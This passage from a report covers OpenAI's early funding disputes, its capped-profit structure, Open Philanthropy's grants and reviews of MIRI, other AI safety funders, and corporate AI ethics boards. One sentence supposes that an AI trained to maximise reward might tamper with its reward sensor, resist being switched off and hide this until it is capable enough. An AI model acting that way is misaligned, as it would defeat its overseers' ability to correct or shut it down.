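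Musk answered within minutes that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman wrote the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

Altman testified at the trial that the co-founders thought no single person should control AGI (OPB, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026). The emails support his account, but money mattered too. Altman also testified that he had wanted a fairer share of the equity for Brockman and Sutskever. Fortune (2026) quotes notes from that September in which Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion.

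Brockman's notes from November are the most damaging to OpenAI. He and Sutskever had concluded that they "truly want the b-corp", meaning a public benefit corporation. Brockman expected Musk to say, correctly, that they had not been honest about still wanting a for-profit without him. He added that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" by converting it behind Musk's back. OpenAI replies that Musk was then demanding two more board seats and a promise that Brockman and Sutskever would not leave, and that they never accepted. It says Brockman was working out why accepting would be dishonest. The full notes make this credible, but they also show that he expected to end up with a for-profit and wanted Musk out.

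Musk next proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, his car company, which could pay for the research. The founders refused. On 31 January 2018 he told them that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", and in February he left the board. Hoffman had covered salaries and running costs when Musk withheld his money. Even so, according to the trial report *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*, OpenAI raised just under $50 million in 2018 against a goal of $100 million.

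### How the capped-profit company worked

On 11 March 2019 OpenAI announced a new limited partnership, OpenAI LP. In this kind of company, a general partner runs the business while limited partners put in money or work and share the profits. The original charity became the general partner, and investors and employees became limited partners. Most of the staff, about 100 people, moved to the partnership.

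| Party | Financial claim | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The charity | All returns above the investors' and employees' caps | Its board governed the partnership |
| Investors | Returns up to a cap that each negotiated | Only the rights in their contracts |
| Employees | Returns up to a cap | None as partners, though three sat on the charity's board |

The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, so an investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $400 million, the investor would keep all of it. If it came to $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the other $2 billion would go to the charity.

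The cap would therefore matter only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history. The founders thought AGI could make it that profitable, in which case the charity would own most of the gains. In March 2018 Altman had been considering a cap of 50 times investors' money, so the final terms were better for investors.

The charity's board kept the final say. The partnership's first duty was to OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of its mission, and every investor and employee signed an agreement accepting that they could lose some or all of their stake because of this duty. Altman later told Musk that the board could even cancel all the equity if safety required it. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions, such as payouts, where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Of the eight directors in March 2019,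 Brockman and Sutskever worked for the partnership and Hoffman had invested in it, so the rule probably excluded at least those three from such votes.

### What Microsoft's money changed

Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, more than seven times all the donations OpenAI raised up to 2021. Its return was capped at 20 times its investment, or $20 billion. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) takes these terms from a filing by Musk's lawyers, who had a strong incentive to choose the most damaging evidence. The lawyers also quote a Microsoft executive describing returns as capped at $500 billion. That can't have been the cap on Microsoft's $1 billion investment, and was more likely a total for all investors.

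Microsoft's finance chief wrote in an internal email that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and was not "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". OpenAI agreed to leave the figure out of its public announcement, so outsiders knew that a cap existed but couldn't judge how much Microsoft stood to gain.

Microsoft also wanted products. Its board first approved $2 billion, then halved the sum in the hope that having less money would "press OpenAI to commercialize". In 2016, Microsoft had offered OpenAI cheap computing in return for promoting its cloud service. After Musk said the terms made him feel nauseous, Microsoft dropped the promotion and let either side leave at any time. By 2019, OpenAI needed billions of dollars for computing and could no longer be as selective about terms.

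Microsoft invested another $2 billion in 2021, with its return capped at six times that amount, and gained the right to sell products based on any OpenAI model except AGI. In 2023 it agreed to invest $10 billion more, with a cap on its return that started at $60 billion and would grow by 20% a year. The charity would get only 2% of the profits until outside investors had received their returns, valued in the filing at $261 billion.

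None of this gave Microsoft a vote on the charity's board, which could still refuse to release a model or dismiss the chief executive. But OpenAI could now lose the money and computing it relied on if a decision frightened Microsoft. The employees' interests had changed as well. The nonprofit lawyer Rose Chan Loui points out in *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit* that few people were left to stand up for the charity once its staff had moved to the company and acquired a stake in it.

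### What the seat achieved

The best evidence that Karnofsky used his position comes from the 2017 quarrel. Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk, reported after talking to Altman that Karnofsky was "irked" by the for-profit plan and might give much more if OpenAI stayed a charity. Altman mentioned $100 million, but Karnofsky had made no firm commitment. This is Zilis's summary of Altman's account, so the details may be wrong. If it is roughly right, Karnofsky was using the prospect of money to protect the nonprofit. Eighteen months later he was on the board that created the capped-profit company, and the released emails do not show whether he objected or won any of its safeguards.

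Defenders of the grant say that he kept safety and governance on the agenda and pressed OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. That is plausible, but private persuasion is hard to document, and he was one of eight directors. Open Philanthropy planned an in-depth review at the end of the three years, which might have given examples, but its grant page contains no later assessment. The main addition to the page is a statement that the grant "is not an investment" and that Open Philanthropy holds no equity in OpenAI.

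Karnofsky married Daniela Amodei, who had worked at OpenAI, and has since disclosed a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic through her. The 2019 announcement did not specify whether a spouse's stake would stop a director from voting on payouts. According to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, Karnofsky resigned in autumn 2021 over a potential conflict of interest, because his wife and her brother were starting Anthropic as a competitor. Anthropic later hired Karnofsky (Fortune, 2025).

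In the January 2023 podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Karnofsky whether the grant might have done harm. Karnofsky accepted that faster progress was bad because it left less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He called the question "highly debatable". He seems to have counted the grant among Open Philanthropy's better ones, though the transcript is garbled at that point.

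Critics in the effective altruism movement reply that, besides paying for research, the grant led safety-minded people to see OpenAI as a good place to work, and that some of them helped make its models more powerful. Defenders answer that without the grant OpenAI would still have existed and would only have looked for its next investors sooner. They are probably right about its survival, but the money was not trivial. One instalment of $10 million was about a fifth of what OpenAI raised in 2018, a period in which Altman recalled running it "on a shoestring".

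A different criticism is that $30 million bought influence for only a few years. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board in September 2021, around the time Karnofsky left. Loeber suspects that Karnofsky recommended her. If he did, the grant's largest effect on OpenAI's governance may have come in November 2023, when Toner and three other directors voted to dismiss Altman.

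## How large grant programmes grew and how their grants were judged

Open Philanthropy chose causes that were important, neglected (other funders were leaving useful work undone) and tractable (more money and effort could achieve something). It helped pay for the 2015 grant competition. In May 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that AI would be a major priority for the organisation that year. Less than a year later, in March 2017, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million.

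The argument for importance was about "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Writing for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance that it would arrive within 20 years, and he thought the stakes were high enough to outweigh the low probability. Terrorists or authoritarian governments might misuse the technology, or it might cause a catastrophic accident. For example, a system trained to maximise its reward might learn to tamper with the sensor that measures the reward, and to stop people from switching it off. Tests might miss this because the system would only try it once it was capable enough and had enough access to the real world.

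On neglectedness, Karnofsky knew of only one other private funder on a similar scale, Musk, who was by then concentrating on OpenAI. Karnofsky's biggest doubt had been tractability, because he had expected early technical work to be out of date by the time it was needed. He changed his mind partly because the danger might be only 20 years away, and partly because researchers had described specific problems they could start on immediately. He conceded that transformative AI might be more than a century away.

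All three tests relied on judgement, and Karnofsky called his forecast highly debatable. Ten years later, his 10% forecast looks cautious. At first he committed mostly senior staff time, because he saw few grants that were ready to make. He also worried about doing harm, since alarming publicity might lead to premature regulation and turn AI researchers against the subject.

### Two university centres

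In August 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of about $5.6 million over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, led by Stuart Russell. The grant was sixteen times what Russell had won in the 2015 competition. The centre gave graduate students a way to work on AI risk without leaving mainstream computer science.

The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research in most academic subjects, had already made a larger grant in December 2015, when it awarded Cambridge £10 million over ten years for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Huw Price of Cambridge's existential risk centre became the new centre's director, and groups at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley took part. The new centre studied AI's present effects as well as its long-term dangers.

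The Leverhulme gift was worth about $15 million at the exchange rate of the time. The trust had no particular tie to effective altruism, so its decision is good evidence that an ordinary academic funder would pay for work on AI's long-term effects when established professors proposed it.

### Reviewing MIRI's research

MIRI was much harder to assess than Russell's group. It worked outside academia on what it called agent foundations, a mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner should behave. One problem it studied was how such a reasoner could trust conclusions reached by a program like itself. Few people outside MIRI knew the subject well enough to judge the results, so Open Philanthropy organised its own review.

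MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly good. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, which would better show what an extra researcher might add. This also excluded older work that MIRI had done with Paul Christiano, one of the reviewers.

Christiano and three other technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, divided up four of the papers so that two advisers read each one. Open Philanthropy also hired seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result and asked for secrecy, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey reviewed it, after hearing it presented. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research programme. Everyone except the outside reviewers then met for a day to compare impressions.

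The reviewers generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was one paper that its reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. The advisers compared the whole output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. MIRI had spent $1.65 million in 2015, though not all of it on these results.

The advisers also doubted that the research would help even if it succeeded. They strongly agreed that it was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Given deep learning's later success, this part of their judgement has held up well.

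MIRI told Open Philanthropy before the reviews that, whether or not it had made real progress, reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much longer discussions than they had time for. If that was true, the poor reviews were weak evidence about the quality of the work. But a funder can't accept this defence from everybody, because a group that had achieved nothing could say the same. Open Philanthropy took the point seriously but found no better method.

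Christiano, who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problem more deeply than the others. He may also have been more willing to give MIRI the benefit of the doubt because he had collaborated with it before.

Open Philanthropy considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. It settled on $500,000 for one year. It made the grant mostly for reasons unrelated to the papers. MIRI had described early on how hard it is to give machines the right goals, had encouraged other people who now did useful work, and had spent much staff time on the review. Few others were working on the problem full-time, and Open Philanthropy wanted a variety of approaches in case its opinion was wrong.

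The funder also chose the amount to signal to other donors that it valued MIRI but did not endorse MIRI's whole plan. It thought it could have defended anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. MIRI (2016) described the award as its largest grant so far and its second-largest contribution of any kind, and said the money would help double its research team again.

### Why the grants kept growing

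Open Philanthropy had planned to wait two years before reassessing MIRI in depth. Instead, in October 2017, it recommended $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the previous annual amount. It gave two main reasons. It had made more AI grants by then, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like an outsized endorsement. It had also received a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", the result that had been secret in 2016.

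Logical induction is a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. A program might, for instance, have to estimate the probability that the trillionth digit of pi is a seven. The method treats probabilities as prices in a betting market. A program is a logical inductor if no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited loss. Such a trader could keep exploiting any pattern of errors it spotted in the prices, so the program has to learn to correct those patterns.

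The reviewer was a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in safety. Open Philanthropy said it had never before found anyone with similar credentials who was similarly excited about MIRI's technical work. On balance, the views of its technical advisers still left Open Philanthropy sceptical.

The decision makes sense if a funder is looking for rare, very large successes. If most advisers think a project is worthless but one well-qualified person sees a 5% chance that it is extremely valuable, the grant could still be a good bet even though the average opinion is low. Open Philanthropy now thought there was much stronger evidence that MIRI's research had a nontrivial chance of being very valuable.

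However, a funder that keeps asking for reviews will probably get an enthusiastic one eventually, even for a poor project. Open Philanthropy partly guarded against this by requiring strong credentials, and said it would not generally make a comparable grant on one such review alone. But it did not name the reviewer or publish the review with its decision, so outsiders had to trust its description of the review.

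Open Philanthropy next renewed its support for MIRI in February 2019. According to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, a committee on support for effective altruist organisations set the amount by combining its members' judgements. An addition that November brought the grant to $2,652,500 over two years. Open Philanthropy described the pros and cons as much the same as before and offered no new review of the research. In 2020 it gave another $7,703,750, bringing its general support for MIRI to $14.6 million, about 29 times the first grant.

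Late in 2020, MIRI's leaders said the main research direction they had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Since 2024 the institute has put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. The sceptical advisers seem to have been right about the likely outcome. But a single failure is weak evidence about whether funding long shots is a good policy, since most long shots can be expected to fail.

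### How the smaller funders choose

The Long-Term Future Fund, which the Centre for Effective Altruism started in 2017, made much smaller grants, often to individuals. Its first manager, Nick Beckstead, was also the main investigator of the 2016 MIRI grant. He gave mostly to established organisations and explained little about his decisions. A new committee that included Oliver Habryka then funded more speculative projects and published longer explanations.

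EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) describes how committee members voted independently and then discussed the applications until they reached a consensus. They gave $875,150 to 21 recipients in that round. An unexpected donation of about $715,000 had arrived after applications closed, so they reopened the round for two weeks to find uses for it.

Consensus works badly when the best projects look strange to most people, because members who dislike a project can wear down the one who believes in it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which began in 2019 with Tallinn's money, gives a lone supporter more power through a method it calls the S-Process, short for Simulation Process.

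Each evaluator, called a recommender, estimates how much good an extra dollar would do for each applicant at different levels of funding. Suppose a recommender gives laboratory A a value of 10 per dollar for its first $100,000 and 4 per dollar after that, and gives laboratory B a value of 7 per dollar for its first $200,000 and nothing after that. With $250,000 to allocate, the recommender would give $100,000 to A and $150,000 to B. With $400,000, B would get $200,000 and the last $100,000 would go to A, bringing A's total to $200,000.

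The donor scores each recommender in a similar way, by how much each extra dollar would achieve if that recommender allocated it. Software then simulates many ways of dividing the budget among the recommenders. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their numbers during the round, and the donor can make final adjustments. An additional "synthetic" recommender uses the average of everyone's numbers.

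The 2025 results show how much one group's opinion can matter. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists twelve recommenders in three groups, called the Main, Freedom and Fairness Tracks. They recommended $34.33 million in total, including $1,607,000 for MIRI, of which $1,561,000 came from the Freedom Track. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, both sat on the Main Track, which recommended only $46,000 for MIRI, so they evidently did not use their positions to win it a large sum.

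About $1.4 million of MIRI's award was a matching pledge, which Tallinn would pay only if MIRI raised money from other people. The fund introduced these pledges partly to make organisations less dependent on a single donor. The pledges give other donors a reason to contribute, but an organisation that attracts few of them may never collect the full amount.

In the 2026 round, Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a donor, and recommendations rose to $63.13 million. The organisers had expected $2–4 million to come through the Freedom Track, but its recommendations totalled $31.22 million. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that the chief executive of the company that runs the process admitted to delays, confusion and "backlash from some Evaluators". Some applicants whom the evaluators had recommended did not get through. The company later set up a panel of outside organisations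 to advise on disputed grants, and had to correct its earlier messages suggesting that the panel could veto them.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

A much larger funder, the Future Fund, launched in February 2022 and lasted less than nine months. FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, and the people around it financed the fund, and Beckstead left Open Philanthropy to run it. The fund aimed to give between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year to AI safety and other causes concerned with the long-term future. To spend quickly, it gave many outside people their own budgets for grants. By September it had committed about $160 million.

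In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, which did not have enough to repay them. Beckstead and the rest of the fund's staff resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promises. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

Some grantees had hired staff or left jobs because they had been promised grants that would now not be paid. Others had received their money but didn't know whether they could spend it, because American bankruptcy law sometimes lets an estate recover payments made before the collapse, even from recipients who did nothing wrong. The Alignment Research Center, Christiano's organisation, said it would return $1.25 million because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. Effective Ventures, the parent charity of the Centre for Effective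 Altruism, eventually agreed to pay the estate about $27 million.

Open Philanthropy invited grantees who had lost FTX funding to apply for help. More applicants were now competing for less money, so it also paused most new commitments on long-term risks while it decided how much stricter to be. The loss of FTX funding therefore also affected organisations that had never dealt with FTX.

Even perfect judgement of projects by the Future Fund's grantmakers would not have protected grantees, because the problem was the source of the money. Grantees had little chance of discovering the fraud, which professional investors had also missed. They could have protected themselves only by keeping reserves and finding other donors, both of which are difficult for a new organisation.

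### Checks from outside

Few people outside grantmaking have tried to judge the results. The most persistent was an anonymous writer called Larks, who published a comparison of AI safety charities every year from 2016 to 2021. Larks read much of each organisation's research from the previous twelve months and weighed it against the organisation's budget. Larks also compared cash reserves with annual spending to show which organisations needed money soonest. In 2021, the Centre for the Governance of AI had about $3.5 million in reserve, enough for two or three years. Such reserves became very valuable when FTX failed.

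Larks called MIRI a "long-shot bet" on MIRI's own view of the strategic situation, but nearly irreplaceable if that view was right. Open Philanthropy reasoned similarly. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small research group, stood out for producing a lot with about a tenth of the money.

Larks admitted failing to turn the choice of charities into a science. The method relied on one reader to decide which papers mattered, and large academic groups such as the Berkeley centre produced too many to cover. Dividing output by budget also favours groups that publish often over those that train people or work on one hard problem for years. By 2021 Larks had so many conflicts of interest, some confidential, that Larks told readers to assume one for every organisation reviewed. The organisers of the 2015 competition had also faced conflicts of interest. Gavin later published a similar survey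 of alignment research, but said that directing donations was not its main aim.

Nuño Sempere instead checked what individual grantees had done at least two years after receiving their money. For *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), he searched Google and two web forums for the recipients of two funding rounds and compared what he found with what the grants were meant to achieve. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

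| Sempere's judgement | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, met or exceeded expectations, and they received 41% of the money. There was little information about another six grants, and if all six succeeded, the success rate was 74%. Sempere first took the lack of information as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find.

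Sempere published only two of his assessments, to spare grantees embarrassment. One was of Robert Miles, who received $39,000 to make YouTube videos about AI alignment. Miles's earlier videos had averaged about 20,000 views, and the nine he made after the grant averaged 107,000. Sempere called this more successful than expected, at a few cents per view. But he pointed out that Miles had other income, and that views matter only if they lead people to become researchers or donors, or change society in some other way.

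Sempere found the overall result a little disappointing but thought it might reflect the right amount of risk. People who had already done the kind of work they applied for seemed to do significantly better. A fund could raise its success rate by choosing more of them, but it would exclude people who can't afford to work unpaid to prove themselves. The expectations were partly Sempere's own reading of the grants, so a fund with modest aims could score well without achieving much.

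Giving What We Can, a charity that advises donors, assesses funds instead of individual projects. It examined the Emerging Challenges Fund of Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker and adviser to wealthy donors, and found that its processes were generally "working as intended". This suggests the staff were careful, but it's weaker evidence about what the grants achieved.

In August 2026 Giving What We Can needed new funds for catastrophic risks because the two it relied on, Longview's fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, were closing. The Long-Term Future Fund had made more than 820 grants worth almost $35 million since 2017. Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements, but only one, which dealt with nuclear weapons policy, was ready for an evaluation in 2026 (*Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, 2026). Donors who wanted an independently evaluated fund for AI safety would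 have to wait until at least 2027.

### How much one funder provides

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, as part of a plan to work with donors besides Moskovitz and Tuna. Its spending on AI safety was already growing very quickly. Longterm Wiki (2026) quotes an outside estimate of about $46 million for 2023. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August. The 2023 estimate may cover a narrower range of work, so the size of the increase in 2024 is uncertain.

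Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, gives these rough figures for the field, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
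| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Smaller funders | 7 | 33 |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the $566 million listed for 2025 and will supply about 54% of the $1.85 billion expected for 2026. The 2025 share is probably a little high. Manifund counts an $85 million fund that also covers other catastrophic risks, and using Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million instead of the $409 million lowers the share to 69%. Some money is also counted twice, when one funder gives to another.

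Counting by organisation understates the concentration. Moskovitz is providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round and is also a donor to Lightcone Commons, Habryka's new scheme, which works much like the S-Process. The smaller funds have shared people as well as donors. In a statement reproduced by Longterm Wiki, EA Funds and Open Philanthropy acknowledged that their staff overlapped and said they planned to separate. At the time, the chairs of two EA Funds programmes, including the Long-Term Future Fund, also worked for Open Philanthropy.

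The simplest risk is that the main donor loses money or changes their mind. In 2024 Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, stopped funding several kinds of work that Open Philanthropy had supported. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, was among the organisations that had to seek other funding, and Tallinn's fund recommended $1.3 million for it the next year. Lightcone might have closed without a second large donor.

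Dependence can also make grantees reluctant to criticise their funder, though this is hard to detect because people who stay quiet leave no evidence. If most applicants rely on the same few grantmakers, those grantmakers' mistakes are repeated across the field. If Coefficient Giving misjudges an applicant, there may be nobody else who can replace the money. Coefficient Giving's support for a single grantee can be large. It recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, and Epoch AI's *Funders* lists the first $22.7 million in October 2026.

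Coefficient Giving has also reduced the number of people who must agree to a grant, and a typical one now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It took twelve days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. In 2016, deciding on a $500,000 grant to MIRI had involved eight outside reviewers, four advisers and 100 hours of Dewey's time. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution, is 320 times as large as the MIRI grant.

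Coefficient Giving defends the speed by arguing that transformative AI may arrive within a few years, so money is worth more to organisations now than in two years. It also wants the field to be ready for a possible wave of new donations. It says it still turns down many good proposals, and that staff time limits it more than money does. These are reasonable arguments for shorter investigations, especially when a team has a good record, but they are less convincing for large grants to new organisations, which have little past work to check.

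Defenders of Coefficient Giving can reply to concerns about concentration that it did not push other donors out. Karnofsky chose the field partly because it had so few large funders. If Moskovitz and Tuna had given less, donors' shares of the funding would have been more equal, but grantees would have had less money overall. Specialist staff can also compare many proposals that a new donor would struggle to understand. These points answer the charge that Coefficient Giving should have given less, but grantees still need other funders to approach when it refuses them.

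Its share is now falling even as its spending rises, but much of the new money has close links to the AI industry. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI and owns a large stake in it, is expected to be the second-largest funder in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that in March the foundation pledged $1 billion in grants over the following year across all its programmes. Manifund found that by 1 November the foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants or a way to apply for one. Grantmakers also expect large donations from people who have grown rich working at AI companies.

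Some funders have limited their financial ties to AI companies. Astralis accepts no funding from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving said in October 2026 that when it invests in AI companies, it will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it supports. Grantees who want to rely less on Moskovitz may find that most other large donors made their money from the companies whose technology the grantees study.

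## Public corporate ethics boards and why several collapsed, 2014 to 2022

An ethics board usually has only one company to advise, whereas a research group that loses one donor can apply to another. DeepMind kept its board secret, but other companies announced theirs, so more is known about what those boards' members did and why some left.

### Lucid, the Partnership on AI and Aether

Lucid AI, a Texas company with about ten employees, sold software that reasoned about cause and effect. It created an Ethics Advisory Panel, which it claimed was the first at any AI company. *What is an AI ethics board?* (2018), a note by the law firm CMS, quotes Lucid's promise to ask whether everything it built was "great for humanity". There seems to be no record of the panel influencing any decision.

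CMS also asked whether companies needed a separate board or whether their compliance staff could do the job. Its lawyers warned that an extra approval step would slow product releases, and that other employees might treat ethics as the board's job instead of their own.

In 2016 Amazon, Facebook, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI. According to *Technology Ethics in Action* (Green, McNealy and colleagues, 2021), this nonprofit coalition was meant to shape good practice across the industry, improve public understanding and support beneficial uses of AI. It advised many companies and could not overrule any of them.

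The Partnership's recommendations on criminal justice drew a damaging complaint from Rodrigo Ochigame, then a graduate student at MIT, who wrote in 2019 that the Partnership had reduced political questions about the justice system to technical ones. Some American courts used software to predict which defendants would commit further crimes, and in 2016 ProPublica reported that one such program wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants. A developer may be able to make a program's errors fall equally on both groups, but that doesn't settle the political question of whether a judge should use it to help decide who goes to jail.

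Ochigame said the coalition's recommendations "aligned consistently with the corporate agenda", a remark quoted by technology policy researcher Ben Green in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021). This is one witness's account, and the technical advice may still have helped courts that already used the software. But the coalition was unlikely to recommend that customers do without AI, because companies that develop it had founded the coalition.

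Microsoft's committee, Aether (short for "AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research"), was internal. Its members were senior staff from the company's engineering, research, consulting and legal departments. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier put the number of members at 20 in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023).

Aether's most practical work was on what Microsoft calls sensitive uses. Employees, including salespeople, learn to flag projects that might, for instance, significantly restrict people's freedom or expression, as police technology can. According to Horvitz (2018), the Microsoft researcher who had co-chaired the AAAI's sceptical panel a decade earlier, a working group studied new or difficult cases and took them to the full committee for comment. If questions remained, Aether sent a summary, often with several options and their trade-offs, to the company's senior leaders,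 who made the final decision.

Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* illustrates the review with a real customer's request for a face recognition system. Such a review can catch a problem before anyone signs a contract, which outside advisers who meet a few times a year can rarely do. However, leaders who receive a list of options can choose the most profitable one and still truthfully say they consulted the committee.

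Jessica Cussins Newman of Berkeley studied Microsoft's Aether committee as an example of putting ethical principles into practice. A summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) mentions doubts about its influence, because Microsoft won a $10 billion computing contract from the US Department of Defense in 2019. The contract is weak evidence either way, since Aether's members may have had no objection to it, or may have asked for conditions that the public never heard about.

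### Google's nine-day council

On 26 March 2019 Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council at a conference in San Francisco. The council was to consider hard cases arising under the AI principles Google had published the previous June, after staff protests over Project Maven. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019) gave facial recognition and fairness in machine learning as examples. The council would serve until the end of the year and meet four times, starting in April. Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions.

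The eight members were:

- Alessandro Acquisti, an economist who studies privacy
- Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician
- De Kai, a researcher on language technology
- Dyan Gibbens, the chief executive of a drone company
- Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher
- Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank
- Luciano Floridi, a philosopher
- William Burns, a former deputy secretary of state

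The council would review Google's projects and write reports, but it could not veto anything. Walker said the reports would "help keep us honest", according to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an “AI council” to head off controversy* (2019). The same article described the first objections, to Gibbens and James. Inviting Gibbens, the head of a drone company, seemed tactless because Google had just been through a revolt over drone footage. Critics objected to James because of her opposition to gay and transgender rights and her think tank's statements about climate change.

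Acquisti withdrew on 30 March. Two days later a group of Google employees published a letter demanding James's removal. The letter, which Gizmodo reprinted, called her "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant". The employees argued that AI does most harm to people who already suffer discrimination, such as transgender people whom some systems fail to recognise. They wanted representatives of these groups to be at the centre of decisions about AI. They had heard that James was appointed for "diversity of thought", and called this a misuse of the idea of diversity. About 2,500 people eventually signed the letter.

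On 4 April Google told Vox that it was closing the council (Piper, 2019, *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*). It added a note to Walker's announcement saying that the council couldn't work as intended "in the current environment". The members had not held a formal meeting.

James blamed the protesters, and Google for giving in to them. In *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible* (James, 2019), she wrote that employees had called her a bigot, although she was a Black woman who had helped to integrate an all-white school at 12. The other members had lost the chance to question her about her views. Her complaint about how employees treated her doesn't answer their main objection, that her policies would harm some of the people the council was supposed to protect. The employees never explained how Google should hear from its conservative users.

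Bryson (2019) thought the closure was a real loss. In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, she revealed that the first meeting would have spent a whole day testing Google's draft policy on face recognition for weaknesses. The Google staff she had talked to seemed deeply worried about the technology. They told her they had chosen members who knew things Google didn't, and who would speak bluntly but also listen and change their minds.

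These criteria were sensible for a private discussion, but Google didn't explain them when it announced the names. It also hadn't properly prepared the members. They learned who else had been appointed only from a late email, and Bryson put off looking up her new colleagues.

For *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, MIT Technology Review asked roughly a dozen specialists what had gone wrong and got conflicting answers. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, doubted that four meetings a year could change products that engineers were constantly revising. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness wanted a body with authority to reject projects. The philosopher Patrick Lin complained that an ethics board should have more than one trained ethicist.

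Bryson's answer to Lin was that Google had never called the council an ethics board and had wanted people with as many different kinds of knowledge as possible. Raicu's objection is harder to answer. Bryson estimated that one day was at least a quarter of the time Google wanted from each member, so the council would have given Google no more than about four days of advice in 2019. That might have been enough to improve one policy, but not to oversee the company.

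### Axon's board and the Taser drone

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board that worked for several years. Its members included specialists in computer science, privacy, civil liberties and law enforcement. The chair was Barry Friedman, who founded the Policing Project at New York University's law school, and the project's staff did research and drafted reports for the board. Members received $5,000 a year, another $5,000 for each meeting they attended, and their travel costs. The board had two official meetings a year, so a member who attended both would have earned $15,000.

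The board could only advise, but Axon's operating principles required the company to consult it before announcing a product such as an armed drone. Axon followed some of the board's most important advice. It left face recognition out of its products, withdrew a new tool for collecting data from social media, and supported legislation to control licence plate readers. It also set up a separate group of community representatives because the board insisted that Axon's ultimate customers should be the public, not the police.

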